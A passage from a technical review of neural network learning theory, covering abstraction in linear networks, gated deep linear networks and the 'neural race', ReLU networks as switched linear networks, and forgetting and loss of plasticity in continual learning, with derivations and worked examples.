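The training loss falls throughout. With three or four concepts, the test error can rise and fall several times, though Yang, Park and colleagues had to select the starting weights to show this. If the coupling starts negative, which is equally likely, it pushes the output the wrong way from the beginning and there is no false progress. The effect is also weaker when the inputs have many dimensions, partly because the couplings then start much smaller than the diagonal entries.

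The coupling can also permanently prevent the network from producing the weak concept in the combination. The equation for w₂₂ contains the term −(d₁ + d₂)w₁₂², which roughly halves that entry's growth rate at time 0.6 in the example. If the coupling starts too large, or the concepts are too similar in strength, it can push w₂₂ almost to zero before the entry has grown. The proof that all concepts are eventually learned rules this out by assuming small starting weights and well-separated variances.

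In 2024, Yang, Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained it to draw big red, big blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The drawings first moved towards the combination, then shifted towards the training examples that shared the stronger concept, and finally became small and blue. The error fell, rose and fell again. Changing the contrast between red and blue reversed which concept the model learned first, as the theory predicts. The coupling has no direct counterpart in such a model, so the experiment supports the predicted course of learning more than the mechanism.

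### When a concept keeps its direction across contexts

In Rydel's networks, a relation has the same displacement everywhere by design. An ordinary network has to learn the additive structure described in the previous section, in which a change of shape shifts the hidden activity in the same way whatever the colour. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that if two concepts have ten values each and the representation is exactly additive, 20 suitable combinations are enough to train a linear classifier that classifies the other 80 correctly.

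In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived how this consistency develops during training. They call it abstraction and measure it by α, the cosine of the angle between the circle-to-square change for red objects and the one for blue objects. When α = 1, the two changes point the same way. A linear classifier that learned shape from red objects misclassifies a fraction of about Φ(−mα) of blue ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the separation of the blue shapes relative to their spread. For m = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

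An earlier paper, *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025), proved that α is 1 for every concept at all global minima of a two-layer ReLU network trained to output the concepts themselves with a penalty on large weights. This holds for inputs ranging from completely unstructured to already matching the labels. The theorem does not cover how a network reaches such a minimum, or how abstract it is on the way there.

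The exact solution applies to a two-layer linear network with two binary concepts that the data treat symmetrically. It also assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden activity, subject to a penalty on their size. Two components of the hidden activity then determine α. The shape component is the part of the circle-to-square change that is the same for both colours, and the interaction component is the part that reverses with colour. If q is the size of a component, and g is its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets, then in suitable units

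dq/dt = 2gq/(1 + q)²

and α = (q_shape − q_interaction)/(q_shape + q_interaction). Integrating shows that ½q² + 2q + ln q increases by exactly 2gt.

While q is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2g, so the component with the larger g becomes much larger than the other. Once q is large, it grows only like √(gt), and the ratio between the two components shrinks. Suppose g is 1 for shape and 0.25 for the interaction, and both components start at 0.001. Abstraction rises from 0 to 0.98 by time 4.7, then falls to 0.51 at time 40 and 0.34 at time 2,600. It tends to 1/3 because the ratio of the interaction component to the shape component tends to √0.25. It would tend to 1 if either the inputs or the targets had no interaction component.

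The final value of α does not depend on the starting weights, but its peak does. With very small starting weights, α comes arbitrarily close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1/q₀, where q₀ is the starting size. With very large starting weights, α hardly exceeds its final value. Unlike the swing-by error, α does not recover after it falls, so in this model stopping training early can leave a representation that generalises better to new contexts.

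Yang, Saxe and Latham proved that in deeper linear networks with balanced layers, abstraction changes steadily from layer to layer, from the inputs' level towards the targets' level. When the targets are more abstract than the inputs, adding layers raises the final abstraction of the last hidden layer. For example, if the inputs have abstraction α = 0 and the targets have α = 0.92, the last hidden layer ends at 0.66 in a network with one hidden layer and 0.83 in a network with three.

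They also derived equations for infinitely wide two-layer networks with either the S-shaped erf activation or ReLU. The erf networks behave much like linear ones. In ReLU networks, abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even with perfectly abstract targets, α before the activation reaches 1 only if the interaction component of the inputs is no stronger than their shape component. The inputs in the theorem of Wang and colleagues meet this condition, so the two results are compatible. Neither activation raises α above its value just before the activation.

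In small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes, the effects went in the direction the linear theory predicts. Smaller starting weights gave a higher peak, and later layers and deeper networks ended with higher abstraction. Results from Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, also gave some support to the claim about activations. Removing one activation function just before the measured layer increased abstraction for all 18 concepts tested, each a pair of languages such as English and Spanish. Classifiers transferred at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

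## ReLU networks described as switched linear networks

A ReLU unit either passes on its input unchanged or outputs zero, so a ReLU network is a linear network in which each input switches some of the units off. If the pattern of switching stays the same during training, the equations for deep linear networks can describe how a ReLU network learns a nonlinear task. In the small tasks that researchers have solved this way, the network settled on the pattern that allowed the fastest learning, and this pattern often used the same hidden units in several contexts.

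### Gates and effective datasets

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced the gated deep linear network. It consists of linear parts, each with a gate that is 1 (on) or 0 (off) for a given input. The researcher specifies the gates for every example as part of the dataset, and training changes only the weights. A pathway from input to output carries a signal only when every gate along it is on.

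In a simple example from the paper, the input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently between −1 and 1. The target is x₁ in one context and x₂ in the other, and the two contexts are equally common. If a linear network receives only the two numbers, its best possible output is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which halves the squared error of an untrained network. A gated network with one pathway for each context solves the task exactly.

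Each pathway p has its own correlation matrices:

Σʸˣ(p) = ⟨g_p y xᵀ⟩, Σˣ(j, p) = ⟨g_j g_p x xᵀ⟩

Here g_p is 1 when pathway p is on and 0 when it is off, and the angle brackets denote an average over all examples. Together these matrices make up the pathway's effective dataset. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1/3 and its pathway is on half the time, so Σʸˣ for that pathway is [1/6, 0] and its Σˣ has 1/6 on the diagonal. The best weights are therefore [1, 0]. The two pathways are never on at the same time, so the matrix Σˣ that links them is zero and neither affects the other.

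The gates appear nowhere else in the gradient flow equations. Each pathway therefore learns like a deep linear network trained on its own effective dataset, except that pathways active on the same input share the same error.

### Why shared pathways learn faster

The equations separate into modes under the same two conditions as in an ordinary linear network, except that the input and output patterns must also match across the effective datasets. For one mode, let b_e be its strength in connection e, and let a_j be the product of these strengths along pathway j. Then

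τ db_e/dt = Σ_p (product of the other strengths along p) × [s(p) − Σ_j d(j, p) a_j]

The outer sum covers every pathway that passes through connection e, and the inner sum covers every pathway with the same output as p. Here s(p) is the mode's strength in p's effective dataset, and d(j, p) is the variance of the mode's input pattern, counting only examples for which j and p are both on. With a single pathway that is always on, the equation reduces to the one-mode equation from earlier sections.

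The bracket is the remaining error on the examples for which p is on. Every pathway that contributes to the same output reduces this error, so a fast pathway can remove it before a slow one has grown, just as one of two hidden units can take over a single mode. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen call this competition the neural race.

In the 2025 lecture, Saxe says a pathway learns faster if it has strong correlations in its effective dataset, few layers, large or unequal starting weights, or connections shared with other pathways. Sharing speeds learning because a connection's rate of change is the sum of contributions from every pathway that uses it, so a connection used by ten pathways receives ten contributions instead of one.

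### Generalising to untrained routes

The 2022 paper tested the effect of sharing on a routing task, in which the network has to carry information from a chosen one of M input domains to a chosen one of M output domains. Saxe compares this to translating between French, German and Spanish, which have different words but similar underlying structure. Each domain has its own input or output weights, and all the routes share one hidden weight matrix between the input and output weights. The gates switch on the input weights for the chosen source, the output weights for the chosen destination and the shared matrix.

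The main simulation had seven input domains and seven output domains. The data were four items with seven properties each, arranged in a tree. Each input domain was trained with only four of the output domains, so training covered 28 of the 49 routes. Starting from small random weights, the network learned to give the correct properties on the 21 untrained routes too. In the first hidden layer, an item produced the same activity whichever input domain it came from, so output weights trained on this activity from one domain also worked for the others.

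For one mode, with strength b₁ in the input and output weights and b₂ in the shared matrix, the reduced equations are

τ db₁/dt = (1/M) b₁b₂(s − d b₁²b₂)

τ db₂/dt = b₁²(s − d b₁²b₂)

The factor 1/M arises because each set of input weights is on for only one in every M trained routes, while the shared matrix is always on. The shared matrix becomes about √M times as strong as the other layers, or 2.6 times for seven domains.

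The gates allow routes to share hidden activity but do not require it, since different routes could use different hidden patterns. To find out why training favours sharing, Saxe and colleagues compared networks in which each group of P routes shared its own hidden matrix. When all M² routes are trained, the factors 1/M and 1 in the equations become √P/M² and P/M². If the layers start in the proportions they tend towards during training, the speed of learning at any given strength is proportional to P^(2/3). With ten domains, a single matrix for all 100 routes learns about 22 times as fast as 100 separate matrices, and a matrix for every four routes learns 2.5 times as fast.

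This advantage is smaller when fewer routes are trained. In simulations with ten domains, networks generalised reliably to untrained routes only once about 40% of the routes were in the training set. Networks with large starting weights fitted every trained route but failed on the others, because each input domain kept its own random hidden activity.

The paper then reports experiments on real images. One applied 100 pixel shufflings to MNIST digits and 100 relabellings to the answers, giving 10,000 routes. Another applied 40 rotations and 40 relabellings to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, giving 1,600 routes. In both, networks performed nearly as well on untrained routes as on trained ones when training covered about 40% of all routes. In versions of the digit task with 1,600 routes, networks with a leaky ReLU activation needed only about 25%.

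For every untrained route, the gates in these networks selected the right input and output weights, so the experiments tested only whether parts trained in other combinations would work together, not whether a network could learn which parts to use. The photographs had also passed through layers of an image classifier already trained on CIFAR-10. The 2025 scaling results of Redhardt, Akram and Schug suggest that explicit gates are not always necessary.

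### When a ReLU network has a useful equivalent

The output of a ReLU unit is its input z multiplied by a gate that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to connect ReLU networks to gated deep linear networks. It defines a rectified linear network as a gated deep linear network that gives the same output as a particular ReLU network on every training example throughout training.

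Every ReLU network has an equivalent switched linear network, because copying each hidden unit and setting its gate to match the original unit's activity produces one. This copy explains nothing, since it has as many separately gated parts as the original has units. As *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant for any fixed pattern of active units, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about a million for 20 units. The equivalent is useful only if many units switch on and off together, so that a few pathways can represent them all.

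According to Saxe, the reduced equations are exact for a ReLU network under three conditions. The gates must match the units' actual activity on each example, each unit must be active on the same examples throughout training, and the starting weights must be aligned. Networks with small random weights often come close to meeting these conditions, but not always.

Two of the conditions have partial support. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ReLU networks with small starting weights can align before the loss falls much. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that the number of switches per input during training grew at most in proportion to the square root of the network's width, so only a tiny fraction of units switched in very wide networks. However, that result covers networks in which only the biases, the constants added to each unit's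 input, are trained. Training the weights as well could cause more switching.

### A task with a linear and a nonlinear solution

XOR is a standard example of a task that no linear network can solve: the target is +1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. Jarvis and colleagues added a third input that gives away the answer, with a size Δ that they could vary:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Target |
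|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |

When Δ is above zero, a network can solve the task using x₃ alone. A ReLU network can do this with two kinds of hidden unit, one active when x₃ is positive and the other when it is negative. The equivalent gated network has two pathways, each on for two examples. A ReLU network can also solve the task with four kinds of hidden unit, each active for one example. This solution is equivalent to a gated network with four pathways and works even when Δ is zero.

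The strength s of each pathway follows from its effective dataset. In the two-pathway network, x₁ and x₂ cancel over the two examples that share a pathway, which leaves only x₃. Each pathway is on for half the examples, so s = Δ/2. In the four-pathway network, nothing cancels, so the full length of the input, √(2 + Δ²), contributes to s. Each pathway is on for only a quarter of the examples, so s = √(2 + Δ²)/4.

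Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the two networks should be about equally fast when

Δ/2 = √(2 + Δ²)/4

Squaring both sides gives 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², so Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The one-mode formula gives the following half-times for τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001:

| Δ | s, two pathways | s, four pathways | Half-time, two pathways | Half-time, four pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
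| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | Never | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

At Δ = 0.82 the four-pathway network is still slightly ahead, because its modes have lower final values. For this starting strength, the half-times are equal at about Δ = 0.93, and this crossover moves closer to √(2/3) as the starting weights shrink.

Jarvis and colleagues compared these predictions with a ReLU network that had 128 hidden units and very small starting weights. At each value of Δ they tested, its loss closely followed that of whichever gated network learned faster. Below the crossover, the ReLU network therefore learned the nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available.

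Small weights, rather than speed, could also explain the outcome. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, calculated which solution has the smallest sum of squared weights. The sum is 4/Δ for the two-pathway solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-pathway one, and these are also equal at Δ = √(2/3). In both solutions, s is exactly 2 divided by the sum of squared weights, so the faster solution always has smaller weights and this task cannot distinguish the two explanations. Jarvis and colleagues did not penalise large weights, but gradient descent from small starting weights often favours small final weights anyway.

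### Units that respond in several contexts

A second task has eight items and three contexts, A, B and C. The input has one unit for each item and one for each context, and training covers all 24 combinations. Some output properties are the same in every context. The others are divided into three blocks, each of which should be active in only one context. A linear network cannot solve this task because it can only add the effects of item and context, while here the context determines which of an item's properties apply.

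Jarvis and colleagues found that the ReLU network behaved like a gated network with four pathways. A common pathway is always on, receives both the item and the context, and learns whatever a linear network can. The other three receive only the item, and each is on in two of the three contexts. They found no separate group of hidden units for each context. This is mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience for units that respond in more than one context.

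Pathways that are on in two contexts can still produce an output that is correct in only one. Suppose a property belongs to context A's block and has the value +1 for half the items and −1 for the other half. For an item with the value +1, the pathways contribute:

| Pathway | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On in A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | Off |
| On in A and C | 1/3 | Off | 1/3 |
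| On in B and C | Off | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each pathway produces some wrong output, which the others cancel. If one pathway changed without the others, the network would make errors in two contexts.

The gated network's loss matched the ReLU network's throughout training. Their outputs agreed in the samples Jarvis and colleagues compared, as did the relative positions of the examples in the hidden layer. A gated network with a common pathway and one pathway for each single context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network.

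### How much of the uniqueness argument is proved

Jarvis and colleagues state that only one pattern of gates reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units, and that this pattern is also the fastest that the network can implement. Their argument combines several theorems with a simulation:

1. A ReLU unit uses the same weights to set its gate and to pass on information, which limits the possible gates. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a unit can gate only by context or respond to a single example.
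2. Removing an input or an output from a pathway's effective dataset can never increase the strength of its modes, so a pathway that uses all of them learns at least as fast.
3. The inputs and the common pathway's outputs are all positive, so removing examples can only weaken the correlations. The common pathway is therefore the fastest one possible.
4. After the common pathway has finished, a pathway for a single example can use only that item's input, so by the result in step 2 it is slower than one that covers several items.
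5. This leaves pathways that are on in one context and pathways that are on in two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both, and the two-context pathways learned faster and matched the ReLU network. When they trained all six pathways together, the one-context pathways stayed inactive.

The first step is weaker than it looks. The proof considers two items and two contexts and shows that no unit can be on for item 2 in context 1 and item 1 in context 2 but off for the other two combinations. A unit's input is the sum of an item weight and a context weight, so the inputs for the two "on" combinations add up to the sum of all four weights, as do the inputs for the two "off" combinations. The unit would need the first total to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

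Other gates that depend on both item and context are still possible. For example, with weights of −1 and 2 for the two items and −1 and 2 for the two contexts, a unit is off for one combination and on for the other three. The proof also excludes gating by item, but a separate pathway for each item could use the context to solve the task exactly. These pathways may well learn more slowly than the four, since each would have only three of the 24 examples to learn from, but the theorems do not show this. The close match with the ReLU network is therefore better evidence for the four pathways than the uniqueness proof is.

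Step 5 also doesn't explain why two-context pathways beat one-context pathways. Suppose every context has the same tree of properties, and consider a pattern that separates some items from others. If its strength in the context-independent properties alone is set to 1, the pattern starts with a strength of 1.15 in the common pathway, 0.82 in a two-context pathway and 0.47 in a one-context pathway. Once the common pathway has learned all it can, each item's remaining errors add up to zero across the three contexts. The errors in A and B then sum to the opposite of the error in C, so the pattern has a strength of 0.27 in both a two-context pathway and a one-context pathway. If the two pathways have equal starting strengths at that point, the reduced equations give them identical learning curves from then on. The two-context pathways therefore probably win because they get a head start while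 the common pathway is still learning.

In other settings, ReLU networks can reach several solutions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) trained ReLU networks with only two hidden units on ordinary XOR. The 296 networks that learned the task found six qualitatively different solutions.

The outcome of the race can also depend on the scale of the starting weights, even when it doesn't affect what the network initially computes. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, built pairs of ReLU networks with identical initial features and predictions but differently scaled weights. Both networks in a pair ended with the same predictions, but in one all the units shared the learned feature, while in the other a single unit acquired it and the contributions of the rest vanished.

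### More contexts and a second hidden layer

To see whether reuse increases with the number of contexts, Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks on three, four and five contexts, using the same tree of properties in each. The matching gated network always had one common pathway, plus one pathway per context that was off in that context and on in all the others, so with five contexts each of these pathways was on in four. The gated network's predicted loss curves agreed closely with those of the ReLU networks.

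This version of the task is symmetrical enough for an exact solution. With three contexts, each two-context pathway follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − ½ d a)

The factor of one half appears because each of the other two pathways is on in one of the contexts where this pathway is on, and cancels part of its output there. Each pathway therefore has to grow to 2s/d, twice the value it would reach alone.

A second hidden layer removes the restriction on gates from step 1, because its units can respond to combinations of item and context that a single layer cannot detect. The ReLU network made little use of this added flexibility. Every unit in its first hidden layer was active for every example, so that layer was effectively linear. The second layer again had a common pathway and pathways that were active in two of the three contexts.

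The theory was less accurate for these deeper networks. Jarvis and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks and 100 gated ones, and the timing of learning varied between runs in both groups. The common pathway aligned with the data at around epoch 500. The other pathways appeared only at around epoch 12,000 and did not always align with the same patterns, so some runs never learned exactly the best features. The most typical ReLU run closely matched the most typical gated run, and the two groups varied in similar ways, but the equations could not predict how an individual run would go.

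### Reuse, modules and new combinations

In the theory of rules and memorised items, a separate module generalises perfectly if it receives only the features that a rule needs. The neural race suggests that gradient descent may not build such modules, because shared parts often learn faster than separate ones. Whether sharing harms systematic generalisation depends on what the network shares.

In the routing task, the network can generalise because all the routes use the same hidden code, which lets any trained input domain work with any trained output domain. The input and output weights are still separate modules, but the researchers created that separation through the gates.

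In the context task, the ReLU network developed its own, less tidy gating. To give the right answer for an item in one context, it has to balance contributions from three pathways, each also used elsewhere. Jarvis and colleagues argue that reuse and modularity are compatible, since the pathways are structured and the network can use them in several contexts. The experiment shows that a network can learn structured features without a separate module for each context, and that looking for context-specific units would miss this structure. It does not show how the network would handle a new combination of item and context, because the training set contained every item in every context.

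Mixed selectivity in single units also does not determine how consistently the whole hidden layer represents a concept. Yang and colleagues measured that consistency directly, and they cite experiments in which networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation, often represented concepts more consistently across contexts than ReLU networks did. The choice of activation may therefore matter as well as the amount of reuse.

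Other pressures can favour modules. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks with ReLU-type activations became modular when the noise in their units grew with activity, or when training included an equivalent penalty. Modular networks also generalised better to new combinations. Whittington and Dorrell explain a similar effect by arguing that, when activity cannot be negative and high activity is penalised, a network minimises the penalty by giving two independent variables a unit each. The bias towards reuse therefore applies to plain gradient descent from small weights and may not hold if training penalises different things.

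### Finding the gates

The theory predicts how fast a given set of gates will learn, but it does not supply the gates. In the XOR and context tasks, Jarvis and colleagues proposed plausible gates and checked them against a trained ReLU network. They also tested a simple way to recover gates automatically:

1. Train the ReLU network several times, and every 100 epochs record which examples activate each hidden unit.
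2. Group the recorded patterns into a chosen number of clusters.
3. Use the average pattern of each cluster as the gates for one pathway.
4. Repeat with different numbers of clusters, and choose the number beyond which the gated network's match with the ReLU network barely improves.

In the three-context task, four clusters gave exactly the four pathways described above. With three, one cluster merged the common pathway with a two-context pathway, leaving gates that were neither clearly on nor clearly off.

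This method needs a trained ReLU network, so it can explain what a network has learned but cannot predict it. It also assumes that each type of unit responds to the same examples throughout training. The definition of a rectified linear network allows gates to change over time, but in both single-hidden-layer tasks the gates stay fixed from the start. If units often switch which examples they respond to, the effective datasets change during training and the exact solutions no longer apply.

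The tasks are also very small, with four examples in the XOR task and 24 in the three-context task. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a gated network with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the original ReLU network. No one has yet shown that a few pathways are enough to describe a large network trained on natural data.

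## Continual learning once activations are nonlinear

Networks with tanh or ReLU activations usually forget more than the linear formula predicts. After many tasks, they can also lose plasticity (the ability to learn anything new), which deep linear networks seem to keep. Theories of nonlinear networks match the linear results most closely when the hidden features hardly change during training.

### Testing the forgetting formula

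In 2022 Braun and colleagues tested the formula on 50 linear, 50 tanh and 50 ReLU networks. Each network learned two tasks in sequence, and the researchers compared its forgetting with ½‖Σⱼ − Σᵢ‖², calculated from the data before training. The linear networks matched the formula. The tanh and ReLU networks typically forgot more, and the calculated values did not predict how much. The same happened when they trained one network of each kind on five tasks in a row.

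The XOR task shows how wrong the formula's prediction can be. Without the third input that reveals the answer, the task's four examples are already whitened, and neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the target of 1 or −1, so Σʸˣ is zero. If a second task reverses every answer, its Σʸˣ is also zero, and the formula predicts no forgetting. That is correct for a linear network, which outputs zero on both tasks and learns neither. A ReLU network with four hidden units can solve each task exactly. After it learns the second task, its answers to the first are all wrong by 2, and its loss on the first task has risen from 0 to 2.

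With nonlinear activations, the derivation fails at the step that multiplies out the squared error. That step assumes the output is Wx, so learning depends on the data only through Σˣ and Σʸˣ. In a nonlinear network, the loss also depends on patterns that these averages leave out, such as the product x₁x₂ in XOR.

If both tasks use the same whitened inputs, the missing part is easy to calculate. Let rᵢ be the part of task i's targets that the best linear map cannot explain. A network that fits every target of both tasks exactly forgets

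½‖Σⱼ − Σᵢ‖² + ½⟨|rⱼ − rᵢ|²⟩

The first term is the linear formula and the second is never negative, so if a network learns more than a linear one could, it also has more to forget. In the XOR example, the second term accounts for the whole loss of 2.

If the two tasks use different inputs, the last step of the derivation fails as well. When the inputs are whitened, only one linear map minimises the second task's loss, but a nonlinear network can fit that task's examples in many ways that produce different outputs on the first task's inputs. How much the network forgets then depends on its starting weights and the course of training as well as the data.

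Braun and colleagues also found that the nonlinear networks' layers quickly became unbalanced. In a ReLU network, gradient flow still conserves each hidden unit's imbalance, but the entries of W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ that compare two units can change when an example activates only one of them. In a tanh network, even a single unit's imbalance changes, because its output no longer equals its slope times its input. The exact learning curves no longer apply once balance is lost, but this loss cannot explain why the forgetting formula fails, since Dominé and colleagues showed that linear networks overwrite earlier tasks regardless of imbalance.

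*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) compared several activation functions on pairs of tasks and found that their ranking changed greatly with the tasks and the relationship between them, so we can't conclude that one function always causes more forgetting than another. The starting weights also matter. In 2025 experiments by Jarvis and colleagues, changing only those weights changed the shape of the forgetting curve.

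### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity, in which a network loses its ability to learn new tasks, needs a separate explanation from forgetting because either can occur without the other. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) lists several known causes. For example, a ReLU unit that is off for every input receives no gradient, and one that is on for every input no longer adds any nonlinearity.

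Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, proved that a one-layer linear network does not lose plasticity if its loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and the solutions to its tasks stay within a fixed range. After T steps on a new task, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most an amount that shrinks roughly exponentially with T and does not depend on the earlier tasks. In the whitened case, the same property makes the network forget earlier tasks completely, and what it learned from them does not interfere with new learning.

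For deeper linear networks, the proof covers only diagonal ones, in which each layer multiplies each coordinate by a separate weight. These networks converge on each task in a sequence under the same conditions that guarantee convergence on a single task. Without those conditions, they can fail to converge. For example, a balanced two-layer diagonal network stalls at zero if a new task reverses the sign of a coordinate, as happened when the canary and the salmon swapped properties.

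In 2024, Lewandowski and colleagues tested general deep linear networks on a subset of MNIST that a linear network could fit, giving the images new random labels every 100 epochs. Linear networks with 1 to 16 layers kept their ability to learn, and some extra depth improved it. ReLU networks were much more accurate on the first few tasks, but each eventually did worse than the linear network of the same depth.

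They connect this decline to how often each hidden unit changes sign across inputs. A linear unit is typically positive for about half the inputs, which gives its sign the maximum entropy of 1 bit. If a unit is positive for 99% of inputs, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Mixing some of the identity function into ReLU raised the entropy and preserved plasticity, but networks with a large linear share learned less well. Low entropy cannot fully explain the decline, because networks with a sine activation kept their entropy high and still lost plasticity.

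Their remedy, deep Fourier features, passes each hidden value z through both a sine and a cosine. When one curve is near a peak and almost flat, the other is close to a straight line. The network can therefore behave approximately like a deep linear network while still computing nonlinear functions. (The paper says that, within π/4 of any z, one of the curves stays within about 0.05 of a line. Around z = π/4, however, the best line misses both by about 0.105.)

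Networks with these features memorised random labels for the full MNIST dataset on 100 tasks in a row, although a linear network cannot fit such labels. Lewandowski and colleagues also added the features to ResNet-18, which roughly halved its number of weights, and trained it on ten tasks whose labels went from half corrupted in the first to clean in the last. It beat the other methods on CIFAR-100 and did particularly well on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, but only matched the best of them on CIFAR-10. These networks tended to overfit without strong regularisation.

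None of these tests measures forgetting. The label-noise test uses the same images throughout, and another test adds five classes at a time but keeps the earlier classes in the training data.

Rosseau and colleagues explain plasticity through the neural tangent kernel. Each eigenvalue of the kernel sets how fast gradient descent reduces one pattern of output error. As with the modes of a task, the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the smallest determines how long training takes. A network therefore needs eigenvalues of similar size to learn any new task quickly.

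A network comes close to this if every layer preserves the size of small changes in every direction, a property called dynamical isometry. A deep linear network with square orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input, has this property exactly. A ReLU layer cannot have it for all inputs, because a unit that is off blocks changes in its direction. But isometry does not fully explain the plasticity of linear networks, since training does not keep their weights orthogonal. For example, in a balanced two-layer network, modes of strength 100 and 1 end with weights of 10 and 1 in each layer.

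To keep ordinary networks near isometry, Rosseau and colleagues add a penalty for each weight matrix:

Σ (σ² − 1)²

Here σ runs over the matrix's singular values. The penalty also acts on the weights of ReLU units that are off for every input, so it can turn some of them back on. The team's optimiser, AdamO, applies the penalty separately from the task's gradient. In sequences of up to 1,000 image tasks, their methods consistently outperformed earlier ones, although the margin was smaller when only the labels changed. In reinforcement learning, an agent that cycled 20 times through four small Atari-style games kept learning with AdamO but lost that ability with the standard method.

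The two accounts are partly consistent. The slopes of the sine and cosine are cos z and −sin z, and their squares sum to 1, so the activation step in deep Fourier features is exactly isometric. A sine alone is not, because its slope falls to zero at each peak. However, a concatenated ReLU, which outputs ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), also preserves the size of small changes, yet it did worse than an ordinary ReLU in Lewandowski and colleagues' label-noise test. An isometric activation therefore does not ensure good continual learning.

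### Rich learning raises forgetting

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, with the classes divided into successive tasks. They controlled how much the networks' features changed by varying γ₀, a single number that rescales the output and the learning rate. Learning becomes lazy as γ₀ approaches 0 and is rich at γ₀ = 1.

Forgetting and the change in the hidden features both stayed low up to a threshold value of γ₀, then rose sharply. Average accuracy over all tasks was highest at about γ₀ = 0.1. The networks learned each task less well at smaller values and forgot too much at larger ones. The best value was the same at every width, so it could be found on a small network and reused on a large one.

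Some earlier studies found that wider networks forget less, while another found that this advantage disappears with longer training. Graldi and colleagues' experiments help explain the disagreement. Width reduced forgetting only when it also made learning lazier. Longer training changes the features more, which removes the benefit.

They also derived equations for infinitely wide two-layer networks. Let Δ be the target minus the current output, and let F be the rise in the first task's loss. While the network trains on the second task,

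dF/dt = −Σ Δ₁(x) K(x, x′) Δ₂(x′)

The sum covers every pair of an input x from the first task and an input x′ from the second, and K is the neural tangent kernel. If training on x′ moves the output for x away from its target, forgetting increases. The equation holds for any inputs and any γ₀. In the lazy regime K is fixed, so the starting weights determine how forgetting unfolds. In the rich regime K changes as the network learns, and Graldi and colleagues had to simulate it, using only 30 MNIST images because the simulation takes so much computation. The results closely matched those of finite networks.

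The kernel also shows why sparse hidden activity, in which few units respond to each input, may not prevent forgetting. When only the output weights are trained, two inputs that activate different units do not affect each other. Training the hidden weights too adds a term to K that depends on the slopes of the activation function. A tanh unit is steepest near zero, so two inputs can interfere through units that barely respond to either. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) also concludes that sparse representations reduce forgetting in linear models but are less useful in nonlinear networks.

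These results agree with the linear theory for partly overlapping inputs, at least on the direction of the effect. Linear networks can also forget more in the rich regime when the tasks' inputs differ, as in the earlier example with two inputs 45° apart. The whitened formula predicts the same forgetting in the rich and lazy regimes, but this doesn't contradict the results because the CIFAR-10 tasks use different images.

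The best amount of feature learning depends on how similar the tasks are. When Graldi and colleagues made versions of MNIST more alike by shuffling fewer pixels, the features changed less, forgetting rose only at a higher γ₀, and the best γ₀ moved towards 1. On Tiny ImageNet with 40 classes per task, forgetting fell again at high γ₀, apparently because the features learned on the first task suited the later tasks so well that they hardly had to change.

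### A guarantee for nearly fixed features

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) proved in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* that plain gradient descent can learn a sequence of nonlinear tasks with almost no forgetting. Their network has one hidden layer, the activation t²/2 and fixed output weights. Each task is a noisy version of XOR in which one class clusters around the points μ₊ and −μ₊ and the other around μ₋ and −μ₋. The cluster centres of different tasks are at right angles to each other, and the network is wide enough for learning to be lazy.

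Suppose there are d inputs, m hidden units and n examples per task, and the network takes T steps of size η on each task. After K tasks, the rise in training loss on task k is at most of the order of

ηT√(K − k)/(d√n) + ηT√(K − k)/(d² polylog d) + η²T²K²/√m

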